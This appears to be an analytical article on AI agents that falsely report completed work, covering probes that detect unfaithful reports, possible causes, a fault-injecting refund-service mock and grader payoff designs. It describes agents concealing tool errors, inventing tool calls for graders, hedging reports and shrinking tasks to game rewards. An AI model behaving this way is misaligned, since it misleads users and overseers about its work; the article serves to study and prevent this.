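where $h_1$ comes from the first step, $\bar{h}_{\text{recent}}$ is an average over the last two or three steps before the report, and $h_T$ comes from the step that produces the report. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that calculates the probability of an unfaithful report from a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$.

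The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judges, even though the judges had access to the agent's run. The probe's risk scores were also higher in unfaithful runs before the agent had written its report.

This is weaker evidence of awareness than it appears. Every unfaithful run came from an impossible task, while the faithful runs included both completed tasks and honest reports of failure. Suppose a probe could only tell impossible tasks from possible ones. If a share $s$ of the faithful runs came from possible tasks, its AUROC would be

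$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}.$$

With $s$ at two-thirds, that is already 0.83. The probe might recognise impossible tasks by their wording, because Xu and colleagues had a different language model write the possible ones. That would be less interesting than the agent recognising them by reading the tool's error. Removing the numbers in $h_1$ lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. Those numbers exist before the agent has called any tool, so they can't reflect a failed call, and part of what the probe detects is therefore the task or the prompt.

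Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when writing the report. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a mismatch between an agent's report and what happened in the run doesn't reveal intent.

In the second experiment, when the probe's score passed 0.5, the software asked the agent to review what it had done, check whether its evidence supported its progress, and revise any unsupported report. Under a prompt that told agents not to give up, unfaithful reports fell from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B and from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B. Across all three prompts tested, unfaithful reports fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

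The agents received the same errors as before, so in many runs they must have had enough information to write an accurate report. It isn't clear how much the probe contributed, since the main comparison doesn't include agents that got the review request in every run. The paper also doesn't cover excessive caution, such as reporting a failure after a successful task, which a request like this could increase. The experiment tested impossible tasks, where a careful reader of the run could usually see what went wrong. It didn't test cases such as a refund tool that returns a convincing receipt and does nothing.

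### Five possible causes

Training on services that never fail is only one explanation for false completion claims. The main explanations differ in where they predict the claims will appear.

| Cause | Where false claims should appear | What should reduce them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training only on successful calls | After failed calls, especially silent failures | Practice with services that fail |
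| Graders that reward confident reports | Wherever the grader can't see the work, including when the agent made no call | Graders that compare the report with the calls and records |
| Imitation of human text | In any model that learned from such text, even with little agent training | Training on accurate reports of failure |
| Failures invisible to the agent | Only where nothing in the agent's input shows the failure | More informative tools |
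| Pressure to answer | Where the prompt leaves no room to report a failure | Permission to answer "could not be done" |

Invisible failures explain only some of the cases. They explain late file copies well, and perhaps optimistic reports from subagents. But an agent that reviews 60 of 100 files by itself has a record of every file it opened, and the agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment corrected most of their reports without new outside information.

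Pressure to answer is the explanation with the best experimental support, because researchers changed the prompt and measured the result. Guo and colleagues removed the answer format and told agents not to guess and to report any problem, which reduced concealment in three models by 33 to 48 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that giving models permission to fail helped more than removing the pressure. Removing the instruction not to give up made no difference for Gemma3-12B and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 73.6%. Replacing that instruction with a request to report limitations lowered the rate to 37.7% for Gemma3-12B and 33.1% for Qwen3-8B.

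Many false claims remain even when prompts are neutral, as in OverclaimBench, where agents could have listed the files they skipped. Prompts also don't explain where the habit comes from. When asked to choose one of four options, a model may be so inclined to pick one because its training rewarded answers and never rewarded "I couldn't open the file".

Graders that reward confident reports could produce false claims in all four situations, including claims about calls that never happened. If a grader reads only the final message, an agent that reviews 60 of 100 files can earn as much as one that reviews them all, and it may earn less if it admits the gap. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. They also cite an extreme case from METR, which evaluates AI models. In July 2026,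 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and some expected the scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

The faked calls are good evidence that agents can act on what they expect a grader to see, but not that graders taught them to do so. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether pressure from graders causes overclaiming was beyond their study's scope. Still, this pressure is the only one of the five causes that readily explains both invented files and undisclosed gaps.

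Imitation of human writing probably contributes to every case. A model has no prior experiences, so the obvious source for the ones o3 invented is text written by people. Some agents in the proof review seemed to reproduce the document they expected. Given a single proof with a faulty step, they restated the step correctly, approved the proof and said they had checked it line by line, as people often do when they sign off on a document.

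This explanation is difficult to test because every model is first trained on human text. In Guo and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that probably had less agent training than most of the others, failed to report a missing download tool in 97.5% of tasks. That suggests extensive agent training isn't necessary for the behaviour. But imitation alone doesn't explain why Grok 4.6 neither disclosed a gap nor claimed a complete review in 54 of 100 runs, while Claude Opus 5 never did this.

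The narrow version of the success-only training explanation is that stubs teach an agent to treat every call as successful. This fits the drop in deceptive responses with broken tools from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained on tasks with broken tools. But OpenAI also rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure, so the drop supports the explanation based on graders equally well. The two models also differ in many other ways.

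The later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews, where no tool had failed. This is what one would expect if practice with broken tools mainly corrects claims about broken tools, but the comparison is loose because the tests and models differ.

Smyth and colleagues offer the broad version as an alternative to faulty graders. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, the reward would never distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. An agent that had learned only to produce the claim would behave well throughout training and fail later, when the work became long or tedious. This could explain a false claim made without a tool call, but stubs are only one way to make training too easy. A short task on a realistic service would have the same effect, and for a review of 240 proofs, the agent lacks experience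 with long work rather than with failed calls.

### What can be attributed to stubs

The evidence doesn't fit the strongest form of the stub explanation, which is that agents stop reading return values altogether. If they did, they would report success as often after an error as after an "ok", but explicit errors make a large difference to that rate in every study that compares the two. Many agents that conceal an error mention it in their logs first.

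Ignored return values also cannot explain the false claims in OverclaimBench, except for some in which a subagent supplied the report, because Smyth and colleagues broke none of the tools. Stubs might have contributed indirectly by making "done" the right ending for every practice task, but a grader that never compared the agent's report with its tool calls would be enough to produce the same result.

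In the remaining case, an agent receives a convincing success message, doesn't look up the record, and reports a refund that never happened. Stubs are a plausible cause, since they remove any reward for checking the record afterward. But none of these studies counts how often deployed agents make such a claim after a write, and an agent trained on realistic but very reliable services might do the same.

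Developers don't publish their training environments, so outsiders can't check whether models that practised on stubs make more false claims than models that didn't, or put a percentage on the effect. OpenAI's description of its work on GPT-5 is a partial exception. It mentions disabled tools and tools that return error codes, which teach a model to report a visible failure. It doesn't mention tools that return success but do nothing, where an agent would have to learn to check for itself whether the action happened.

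## Changing the services so that checking pays

A refund service that gives an agent a reason to check needs only a little more code than an ordinary stateful mock. It keeps records, refuses bad requests, lets the agent see the records, sometimes confirms a refund it hasn't made, and lets a retry succeed. The builder should add these features in that order, because silent failures do more harm than good until the agent can detect and repair them.

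### The repaired refund service

```
class RefundService:
    def __init__(self, orders, seed, rates):
        self.orders = copy(orders)           # fresh records for each rollout
        self.seed, self.rates = seed, rates  # fixed for each task
        self.attempts = counter()

    def refund_order(self, order_id, amount):
        if order_id not in self.orders:
            return {"error": "order not found"}
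        order = self.orders[order_id]
        if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
            return {"error": "amount not refundable"}

        self.attempts[order_id] += 1
        n = self.attempts[order_id]
        fault = draw_fault(self.rates, key=(self.seed, order_id, n))

        if fault == "error":
            return {"error": "service unavailable"}
        if fault != "silent":
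            order.refunded += amount
        if fault == "lost reply":
            return {"error": "request timed out"}
        return {"status": "ok", "refund_id": make_id(self.seed, order_id, n)}

    def get_order(self, order_id):
        if order_id not in self.orders:
            return {"error": "order not found"}
        order = self.orders[order_id]
        return {"order": order_id, "paid": order.paid, "refunded": order.refunded}
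```

Both tools use the same records, so a look-up shows a refund only if the refund exists. The rest of the code would not help without these shared records.

The two refusals give the agent a reason to read replies. If it types 1402 instead of 1042, the service replies "order not found", and the agent can still find the right number and finish the task. The message has to be specific enough to act on, because a bare "error" wouldn't show the agent whether to change the order number, change the amount or wait.

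The look-up returns the amount refunded instead of a yes or no, because a yes-or-no field doesn't reveal some silent failures. Suppose order 1042 had a $10 refund last week and a new $15 refund fails silently. A `"refunded"` field would be `true` both before and after the failure. The amount would be $10 instead of $25, but the agent would notice only if it knew the earlier amount, so it may need to look up the order before the refund as well as after. The email tool also needs a look-up, such as one that lists the messages in the outbox.

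Only then does it make sense to add faults. The code has three, and each makes a different habit worth learning.

| Fault | Reply to the agent | Refund on record | What rescues the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `error` | service unavailable | no | Reading the reply and trying again |
| `silent` | an ordinary receipt | no | Looking up the order despite the receipt |
| `lost reply` | request timed out | yes | Looking up the order before trying again |

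If a builder adds only the `error` fault, the agent learns to read replies but still has no reason to look up the order. It can get everything right by retrying after an error and moving on after a receipt, no matter how common errors are.

The `lost reply` fault is there because an agent that has learned to retry after every error will sometimes refund a customer twice. If the refund is partial, the second request also succeeds.

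The agent needs a realistic chance of recovering from a fault. `draw_fault` makes a new draw for each attempt, so if 10% of attempts fail, a retry works nine times in ten. The agent also needs enough turns to recover. Without a fault the refund task takes two calls, but an agent that finds a missing refund, tries again and confirms the result makes five. If the limit is four, that agent fails the task and scores no better than one that never checks. If the grader grades only the final records, a failure that no retry can fix is also useless for teaching read-backs.

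Some agents will learn to send every refund request twice and never look anything up. The second request probably works if the first failed silently, and if the first worked, a second full refund is rejected with "amount not refundable" and does no harm. Repeating a partial refund is harmful, but the agent can tell partial from full refunds by the amount, so it may keep using the shortcut for full ones. One remedy is to penalize an extra write more than an extra look-up. With 10% silent failures and a penalty of 0.05 for each repeated refund request, sending everything twice gains about 0.04 per rollout, while looking up the order at a penalty of 0.01 and retrying only when necessary gains about 0.06.

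### Late records and false alarms

In this code, a successful refund appears in the records immediately, which is the right way to start. Live records sometimes lag, and an agent that has never seen a late record will mistake it for a failure.

The chance that a missing refund has really failed depends on how often refunds fail. Suppose 5% of successful refunds take a moment to appear in the record, and failed ones never appear. If 10% of refunds fail silently, a missing refund has really failed about 69% of the time. If only 1% fail, that drops to about 17%, so most missing refunds have in fact gone through. Silent failures are presumably rarer on a live service than in training, so an agent that has learned to refund again whenever the record looks wrong could do real damage there by refunding customers twice.

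Checking a second time solves most of this but takes another call. Once the agent checks reliably, the builder can make some records appear a call or two late, so that waiting and checking again works better than retrying immediately. The record must appear before the agent runs out of turns. Partial refunds work better for these tasks because the service rejects a duplicate full refund, so an agent that retried too soon would not refund the customer twice.

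### How often should refunds fail?

With the costs assumed earlier, a read-back pays for itself once about 1.4% of refunds fail silently. Visible errors don't count towards that figure.

The upper limit is harder to work out because it depends on how many failures a model can encounter in training and still learn the task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips with six look-up tools, such as a flight search. During training, each tool call could fail at random with the message that the tool "is not available". With failure rates of up to 5%, the trained model planned trips about as well as one trained without failures. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and scores fell on every measure. Wu and colleagues think too few rollouts succeeded for the model to learn from.

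The error rate applies to each call, and trip planning takes many calls, so this result does not establish 10% as a general limit. The demonstrations that prepared the model for this training averaged 9.2 calls. At that length, about 62% of rollouts would contain at least one error at the 10% rate, and 38% at the 5% rate. The refund task has two writes, so a 10% rate on each affects only 19% of rollouts.

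The wording of the error may also have mattered. A model could read "not available" to mean that the tool was gone, although another call would have worked nine times in ten. A model that read it that way would have planned the trip without flight data.

Wu and colleagues tested the models only with tools that worked. Their experiment therefore shows how much failures in training hurt the models' performance, but not whether the models got any better at handling failures.

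A builder can choose the share of tasks that should contain a failure and work backwards. If a task has $k$ writes and a share $q$ of tasks should contain at least one silent failure, the rate for each write is

$$p = 1 - (1-q)^{1/k}.$$

For $q = 20\%$, this gives 10.6% with two writes and 2.2% with ten. With 16 or more writes, it gives less than 1.4%, and checking each write separately is no longer worthwhile. Long tasks therefore need a look-up that covers several writes at once, such as a list of the day's refunds.

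Silent failure rates in training will usually have to be higher than real ones. If a live service silently loses one refund in 1,000, a model trained at that rate in groups of eight sees one failure in about 125 groups, which gives it very little to learn from. But a rate far above the real one can teach the agent to check wastefully. At a silent failure rate of 30%, each look-up gains 0.206. On the live service, with the same penalty per look-up, each one loses 0.009, and the agent makes 1,000 look-ups to find one missing refund.

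Whether that is wasteful depends on how much harm a missing refund does. A penalty of 0.01 per look-up means that one lost refund is as bad as 100 look-ups. For a company that would rather make 10,000 look-ups than lose a refund, checking is worthwhile even if only one refund in 7,200 fails. Such a company can multiply both numbers by 100 for training, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to 10% and the look-up penalty from 0.0001 to 0.01. Every gain and loss from checking is then 100 times larger, but checking is worthwhile in training exactly when it is worthwhile on the live service. Raising only the failure rate could make checking worthwhile in training when it isn't on the live service.

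The failures also have to be unpredictable. If the first refund in every task fails, the agent can learn to send it twice. If refund numbers skip a value after a silent failure, the agent can learn to spot the gap. In the code above, the receipt number depends only on the task, the order and the attempt, so it looks the same whether or not the refund exists.

It is also worth varying the rate itself from task to task. Take long sessions in which the agent handles dozens of refunds, and let half of the sessions have a silent failure rate of 20% and the other half 0.1%. At the start, the agent should expect about 10% of refunds to fail, so checking pays. One missing refund makes it almost certain that the session is a bad one. After 13 clean look-ups in a row, the expected rate is below 1.4%, and the agent does better if it stops checking. With a constant rate of 10%, it would never have a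 reason to stop. (A company that hates losing refunds can lower the price of a look-up, and the agent will keep checking for longer.)

### Repeatable failures

Random failures seem to conflict with the need for repeatable replies, which Lyu and colleagues meet by storing earlier ones.

A service with records, though, can't always give the same reply to the same call. The agent may call `get_order` for order 1042 before and after the refund, and a store that looked up replies by the call alone would return the old record both times. It would also give a retry the same reply as the attempt before it. The builder therefore needs the same history of calls to produce the same replies.

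`draw_fault` computes each fault from the task's seed, the order number and the attempt number. Every rollout in a group therefore gets the same fault on its first attempt at order 1042, whatever it did before. With an ordinary random-number generator that advances on every call, one extra look-up could change which refund fails next.

That makes the comparison between rollouts fairer, but it worsens the distortion from dividing by the spread of the scores. With a silent failure rate of 10% and one refund per task, nine in ten groups contain no silent failure, and if nothing else goes wrong, the division favours skipping the check in all of them. The table shows how many refunds must fail silently before a group of eight rollouts, four of which check, favours checking on average.

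| Faults within a group | Each check costs 0.01, no division | Each check costs 0.01, with division | Free checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different for each rollout | 1.4% | 26% | any rate above 0 |
| Same for every rollout | 1.4% | 57% | any rate above 0 |

A rate of 57% would be absurd. A builder who wants the same faults throughout a group should drop the division or stop penalizing look-ups. The builder can also discard groups in which every rollout completed the task, but the agent is then penalized for unnecessary checks only in groups where at least one rollout failed, so it may check too much. If none of this is possible, the builder can include the rollout's number in the key. The faults then differ within a group, and the builder can still replay any single rollout exactly.

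Shared faults cause a further problem if the agent hardly ever checks to begin with. When a refund fails in all eight rollouts and the agent never looks it up, every rollout scores 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the agent checks 5% of the time, only about a third of groups contain a rollout in which it checks. It may therefore first need examples in which an agent looks up an order, finds no refund and tries again.

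### What agents have learned from practice with failures

Several groups have trained agents on faulty tools or broken calls, though mostly with explicit errors. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested models on 199 single-turn tasks. In one part of the test, the first tool call returned an error, such as a time-out or a rate limit, and the model got credit if it then made the correct call. Four of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-3B with different training. Subtracting the reported drops from the scores on unaltered tasks gives these success rates:

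| Training | Unaltered tasks | After an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General instruction training only | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

After imitating examples of tool use without injected faults, the model did about as well as before on unaltered tasks but almost never recovered from an error (2.1%). This is consistent with the idea that practice without failures destroys the ability to handle them, and with what Lv and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a larger model. But it isn't a clean test of that idea, because the examples may have taught the model to answer in words after any tool reply, whether or not the reply contained an error.

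Reinforcement learning on clean examples did much less harm. The fall from 37.1% to 32.3% could be chance in a test of this size, although two other small models given the same kind of training also did slightly worse after errors.

The altered examples contained typing mistakes, tools with duplicate names and misleading descriptions, but no run-time errors. Even so, the drop caused by errors shrank from 31.5 points to 23.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model retrying more persistently, and their counts support this explanation. Across the six kinds of error, the model failed to make another call 240 times, compared with 380 for the version trained on clean examples. It made a wrong call slightly more often, 462 times compared with 428.

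However, the test sometimes rewards persistence that shows poor judgement. When an error reports that the agent's credentials are invalid or have expired, the agent gets full marks for sending the same request again, which would achieve nothing on a live service.

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, did train on run-time errors, and they advise stopping and reporting the problem when credentials are invalid. They took tool-use tasks from an existing dataset, inserted faults such as time-outs, server errors and garbled replies, and had GPT-5 write a sensible recovery for each. About 80% of the 50,000 examples contained a failure. They fine-tuned four models to imitate the examples, giving extra weight to the text of the recoveries. When a fine-tuned agent meets an error in use, software also finds the most similar of more than 55 stored cases and gives the agent the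 recommended response.

With both parts in place, Gemma 3 12B recovered from 89.7% of failures, compared with 23.8% for the original model. Without the bank, it recovered from 61.4%, so a good part of the improvement came from the software around the agent.

The more revealing comparison is with models that Vuddanti and colleagues trained only on successful examples. The table shows the share of failures each agent recovered from and, after the slash, its false claims of success as a percentage of failures.

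| Model | Successful examples only | Examples with failures, no bank | Examples with failures, with bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% / 32% | 61% / 35% | 90% / 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33% / 32% | 73% / 31% | 95% / 5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 51% / 19% | 81% / 27% | 96% / 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% / 35% | 49% / 43% | 80% / 19% |

Training on failures clearly improved recovery in three of the four models. It did not by itself make the models more honest, since without the bank, false claims of success were more common in three models and about as common in the fourth. An agent can therefore learn how to respond to an error without learning to admit that it couldn't fix it. Success-only training also looks less harmful here than the argument about stubs would suggest. Gemma falsely claimed success after 71% of failures before any of this training, and after 32% once it had imitated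 successful examples.

These results call for some caution because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the agents. An agent that had learned GPT-5's style of recovery might have scored higher for that reason. The full method also slowed Gemma down, from an average of 2.1 steps per task for the original model to 3.2, though an agent that gives up early naturally takes fewer steps.

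None of this shows whether agents can learn to catch silent failures. Vuddanti and colleagues mention silent failure as one kind of inserted fault but report no separate result for it. The case for the `silent` fault in the refund service therefore rests on the reward arithmetic. A builder who adds it should run the three-condition refund test before and after training to see whether read-backs become more common.

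Training agents on rejected calls has had modest effects. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) built about 5,000 training examples by introducing errors into correct tool calls. They made a call too early, repeated it, chose the wrong tool or corrupted the arguments, and had a language model write the resulting error message. The agent had to explain the mistake and produce the right call.

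After reinforcement learning on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B still repaired only 4.7% of broken calls on the first try, up from 0.7%, and 26.4% within five tries, up from 6.8%. Prompting the original model to reflect on the error gave 1.5% and 12.6%. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on a separate benchmark of longer conversations, from 11.0% to 14.9%, so the benefit wasn't limited to the kind of mistake in the training examples.

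The scoring may have held the agents back, and it would certainly discourage read-backs. Su and colleagues give credit for the repaired call only if the agent's calls match the reference answer exactly, and they deduct points if the number of calls differs. Suppose the refund agent gets "order not found", looks up the customer's orders to find the right number, and then issues a correct refund. If the reference answer contains only the refund, the agent gets no credit for its calls.

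## Grading the outcome and the agent's report

Better services don't help if the grader doesn't check what they did. Suppose `refund_order` returns a receipt for order 1042 without refunding anything, and the agent reacts in one of three ways. The call-log grader in the table checks for one call to `refund_order` and one to `send_email`. The state grader checks for a refund on the order and a message in the outbox.

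| What the agent does | Call-log grading | State grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the receipt and emails the customer that the refund is on its way | 1 | 0 |
| Looks up the order, retries successfully and sends the same email | 1, or less if extra calls cost points | 1 |
| Looks up the order, finds that retries fail too, and emails the customer that there is no refund yet | 1, or less if extra calls cost points | 0 |

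Call-log grading gives full marks to the agent that sent the false email. State grading gives credit to the agent that repaired the failure, so reading back the result of a call raises the score when a retry can work. But the agent that misled the customer and the one that told the truth both score 0, because state grading doesn't check the email.

A more detailed list of permitted calls wouldn't fix call-log grading, because whether a call is right can depend on the records. *Learning What to Change* (2026), a paper on tutoring agents, gives the example of logging a learning event. The agent must log one after a student submits new work, but must not log one during an explanation or log the same attempt twice.

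Grading only the text is no better. In the same paper, a model without the paper's training passed a check on the content of its work in 169 of 180 runs but left the records in the right state in only 92. It failed a check for a required change in 63 runs and made a forbidden change in 84. Because nearly every run got the top content score, comparing rollouts by that score would reveal little about the damage to the records. The forbidden changes are also a good reason to compare the whole database before and after each run. A grader that checks only for a refund on order 1042 would miss a second refund on order 1043.

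### How two large pipelines grade records

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that used GPT-5 to write 1,000 practice environments, each with its own database. For every task, generated code compares the database before and after the run and extracts the relevant changes. GPT-5 then reads this comparison and the transcript and gives a score of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A malformed tool call ends the rollout and incurs a one-point penalty.

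The judge is included because generated environments have bugs, and rigid code can fail an agent that did nothing wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with both code and the judge solved 33.5% of tasks on a customer-service benchmark, compared with 29.6% when code alone set the score and 26.4% when the judge saw only the transcript. Results for the latter two methods were mixed. Across three model sizes and four measures, the transcript-only judge produced a better model than code alone in 8 of 12 comparisons, although Wang and colleagues write that code alone improves on the transcript-only judge.

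Letting a judge overrule the database check is risky when failures are silent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to create a routine and the database doesn't change. The judge passes the run anyway, because the transcript suggests that the call succeeded without needing to change anything. A refund call that silently does nothing also leaves the database unchanged and returns a reply that looks fine. In another example, though, the judge correctly fails an agent that updated a duplicate event instead of the real one. But a builder who has injected a silent failure already knows the right verdict and should grade the run with code.

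Agent World Model also ends a rollout with a score of 0 when the server times out or returns an internal error, which happens in about 4% of rollouts. This saves computing time, but it makes the environment no better than a stub for learning to retry or to report a server error, because the agent never practises what to do after one.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, instead show the agent the error message so it can fix the problem on its next turn. Their pipeline, built at Apple, generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps, and they trained 849 models on different mixtures of these tasks. They found that as the data budget grows, more varied tools and databases help more than additional tasks.

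Each task has a verifier, a short program that takes the starting database, the final database and an optional answer, and returns pass or fail. The pipeline keeps a task only if the verifier rejects the untouched starting database and accepts the result of a reference solution. The first check rules out a verifier that would pass a refund task when nothing happened. If a task requires two writes, such as a refund and an email, the builder still has to disable each one in turn and confirm that the verifier fails, because a verifier that ignores the email would pass both checks.

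The optional answer is for tasks that require finding information. The task-generation prompt calls for actions and excludes questions, so the agent normally finishes by calling `complete_task()` with no message. The verifier runs only after that call, and an agent that doesn't make the call within 32 steps fails even if the records are right. Every run that can earn credit therefore ends with the same implicit claim that the work is done. The agent has no separate way to report that it couldn't do the task, and the reference solution shows that the task was possible.

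Szot and colleagues trained their models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. A larger model attempted each task up to four times, and they kept its first success. Training on the full data set raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on the harder AppWorld test from 14.7% to 66.4%, so state grading is a good way to select competent work. But the examples can't have taught the model to admit failure, since they all ended in success.

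It also matters who or what writes the verifier. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One coding agent builds the starting and solved states, and another writes the reward from the task description without seeing the first one's scripts. When a single agent did both jobs, the reward tended to repeat the construction steps instead of measuring whether the task was done. In the refund environment, a grader written that way might look for receipt number R-1 instead of the $15.

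### What correct records can hide

Even a perfect check of the records can't detect a false statement by the agent. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by three models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that mainly scores the end state. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes broke at least one of six additional rules.

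The rules also cover company policy, invented details and unanswered questions, so false completion claims account for less than half of that. The relevant rule is that the agent's statements about its actions must match its tool calls. The models broke it in 1–7% of retail runs and 4–21% of airline runs. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer agreed to it, then never made the call. These figures come from a language-model judge that saw the whole transcript and the correct solution. The researchers checked 150 of its findings by hand and agreed with 89%.

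A simple remedy is to require both correct records and a correct message. *SENTINEL* does this, with a main reward of

$$R_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{DBCheck} = 1 \ \wedge\ \text{CommCheck} = 1\big],$$

which is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that completes the refund but tells the customer something false now loses the point. If the refund can't succeed, though, the database check fails whatever the agent writes, so an honest message still earns the same as a false one.

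### Payoffs for the final report

To make honesty pay after a failure, the grader has to score each combination of outcome and claim.

| | Agent says the refund is done | Agent says it failed or is unconfirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund is on record | 1 | 0 |
| Refund is not on record | −k | h |

Here $h$ is the reward for an honest failure report and $k$ is the penalty for a false completion claim. Suppose refunds fail silently with probability $p$ and no retry can fix them. An agent that never checks always claims success, so it scores $(1-p) - pk$ on average. An agent that checks pays $c$, discovers a failure with probability $d$ and reports it honestly, which gives

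$$(1-p) + p\,[\,d\,h - (1-d)\,k\,] - c.$$

The difference is the value of checking:

$$\text{gain} = p\,d\,(h + k) - c.$$

With $p = 0.10$, $d = 0.9$, $h = 0.3$, $k = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$, the gain is 0.072 − 0.01 = 0.062. This matches the gain when a retry worked 80% of the time, because $h + k = 0.8$ replaces the retry's success rate. If the grader uses only the records, $h$ and $k$ are both zero, and every check on a hopeless refund loses 0.01.

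If retries sometimes work, the gain rises to $p\,d\,[\,r + (1-r)h + k\,] - c$, which is about 0.11 when $r = 0.8$. Retrying is still better than reporting the failure immediately, as long as an honest report scores clearly lower than a completed refund.

As before, the builder should either avoid dividing by the spread of the scores or remove the 0.01 penalty for look-ups, because honest reports earn nothing to offset that penalty in groups where every refund works.

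*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of how agents report failed tool calls, judges whether the evidence available to the agent warrants its report. This standard is fair to an agent misled by a convincing receipt, but as a training reward it would remove the incentive to check, because an agent that can say "the refund is done" based on a receipt alone never needs to look up the order. For training, it is better to judge the report against the records whenever a look-up would have revealed the failure. Penalizing the agent for an undetectable failure, or for a refund that bounced a week later, would only add noise.

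The grader also needs an exception for late records, so that "submitted but not yet showing" counts as honest even if the refund appears a moment later. To do this, the grader can compare the message with the result of the agent's last look-up.

### Ways to game the report

Any reward for admitting failure creates new ways to earn points without doing the work. The next table compares five strategies using the same numbers as before. In the last column, the builder keeps the ordinary state score of 1 for every completed refund, whatever the message says, and adds $h$ and $k$ only for failed refunds.

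| Strategy | Average score with the payoff table | Average score if a completed refund always earns 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim success without checking | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Check and report what the record shows | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Check for show and claim success anyway | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Issue the refund and always write "I could not confirm it" | 0.030 | 0.930 |
| Do nothing and admit it | 0.300 | 0.300 |

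Hedging every report is the best strategy in the last column because it earns the full point when the refund works and the honesty reward when it doesn't, without a look-up. The zero in the payoff table removes this advantage. It also applies to an agent that reports failure when it can see that the refund succeeded. Such a report could lead the customer or a colleague to request a second refund.

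The grader still has to decide whether a phrase like "your refund should be with you soon" claims success. A language-model judge can misread such phrases, and confident wording can mislead it. If it misreads a random 10% of reports, the gain from checking falls from 0.062 to about 0.048, which is tolerable. Systematic mistakes are much worse, because the agent can learn to use whatever phrasing the judge misreads.

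A required field with three permitted values, such as `confirmed`, `failed` and `unconfirmed`, lets ordinary code read the agent's claim. Code can also read the status line that Sethi and colleagues added to their prompt, which worked unchanged in three other agent frameworks. But the field has to agree with what the agent tells the customer. Otherwise the agent can put `unconfirmed` in the field and still promise the refund in the email.

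**Giving up early** earns 0.3 for no work. A competent agent gets much more, but on hard tasks giving up can score higher than trying. An agent that always claims success and completes a share $q$ of its tasks scores $q - (1-q)k$ on average, which is less than $h$ whenever $q$ is below about 53%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the problem worse because it magnifies small differences. If seven rollouts try, fail and admit it for 0.29 each after a deduction for a look-up, while an eighth gives up immediately for 0.30, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65.

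As a safeguard, the grader awards $h$ only if the agent made a genuine attempt and the builder knows that the failure was unavoidable. An agent then gets 0 if it gives up on a task it could have done, or if it sends an impossible amount on purpose to trigger an error and reports that error honestly.

Mixing possible and impossible versions of the same task also helps. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, generate impossible tasks by identifying the tools a task requires, and human reviewers confirmed over 94% of the labels. In their tests of nine models, agents often kept working on impossible tasks, with a "false continue" rate of up to 73.9%. Current agents therefore seem more likely to persist too long than to give up early, but a generous $h$ could change that.

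**Checking for show** means calling `get_order` and ignoring the result. With the rewards in the table, this only lowers the agent's reward, because the look-up deducts 0.01 and changes nothing. A bonus for each look-up could make it worthwhile, so the reward should come only from the outcome and the report. *SENTINEL* includes a penalty for consecutive tool calls that make no meaningful progress on the records. That would discourage empty look-ups, but it could also discourage useful read-backs, which don't change the records either. A safer rule would penalise only identical look-ups with no write in between, and allow one or two repeats in case a record updates late.

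**Shrinking the task** is harder to spot because the final report can be literally true. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studies agents that match fictional orders with delivery records. Some agents removed unresolved orders from the list and reported that every remaining order was complete. A support agent asked for three refunds could do the same by marking one ineligible. The grader should compare the report with the customer's original request, not with a list the agent can edit.

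The same paper shows why the grader needs the records to tell a lie from a mistake. In its examples, one agent worked through all six orders but got some details wrong, and another worked through only three. Both marked all six complete and had half the work right. The paper counts a completion mark as unsupported if no entry for that order cites real evidence belonging to it. A builder could use this test to reserve the larger penalty for marking work complete that the agent never did.

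### GPT-5 and broken tools

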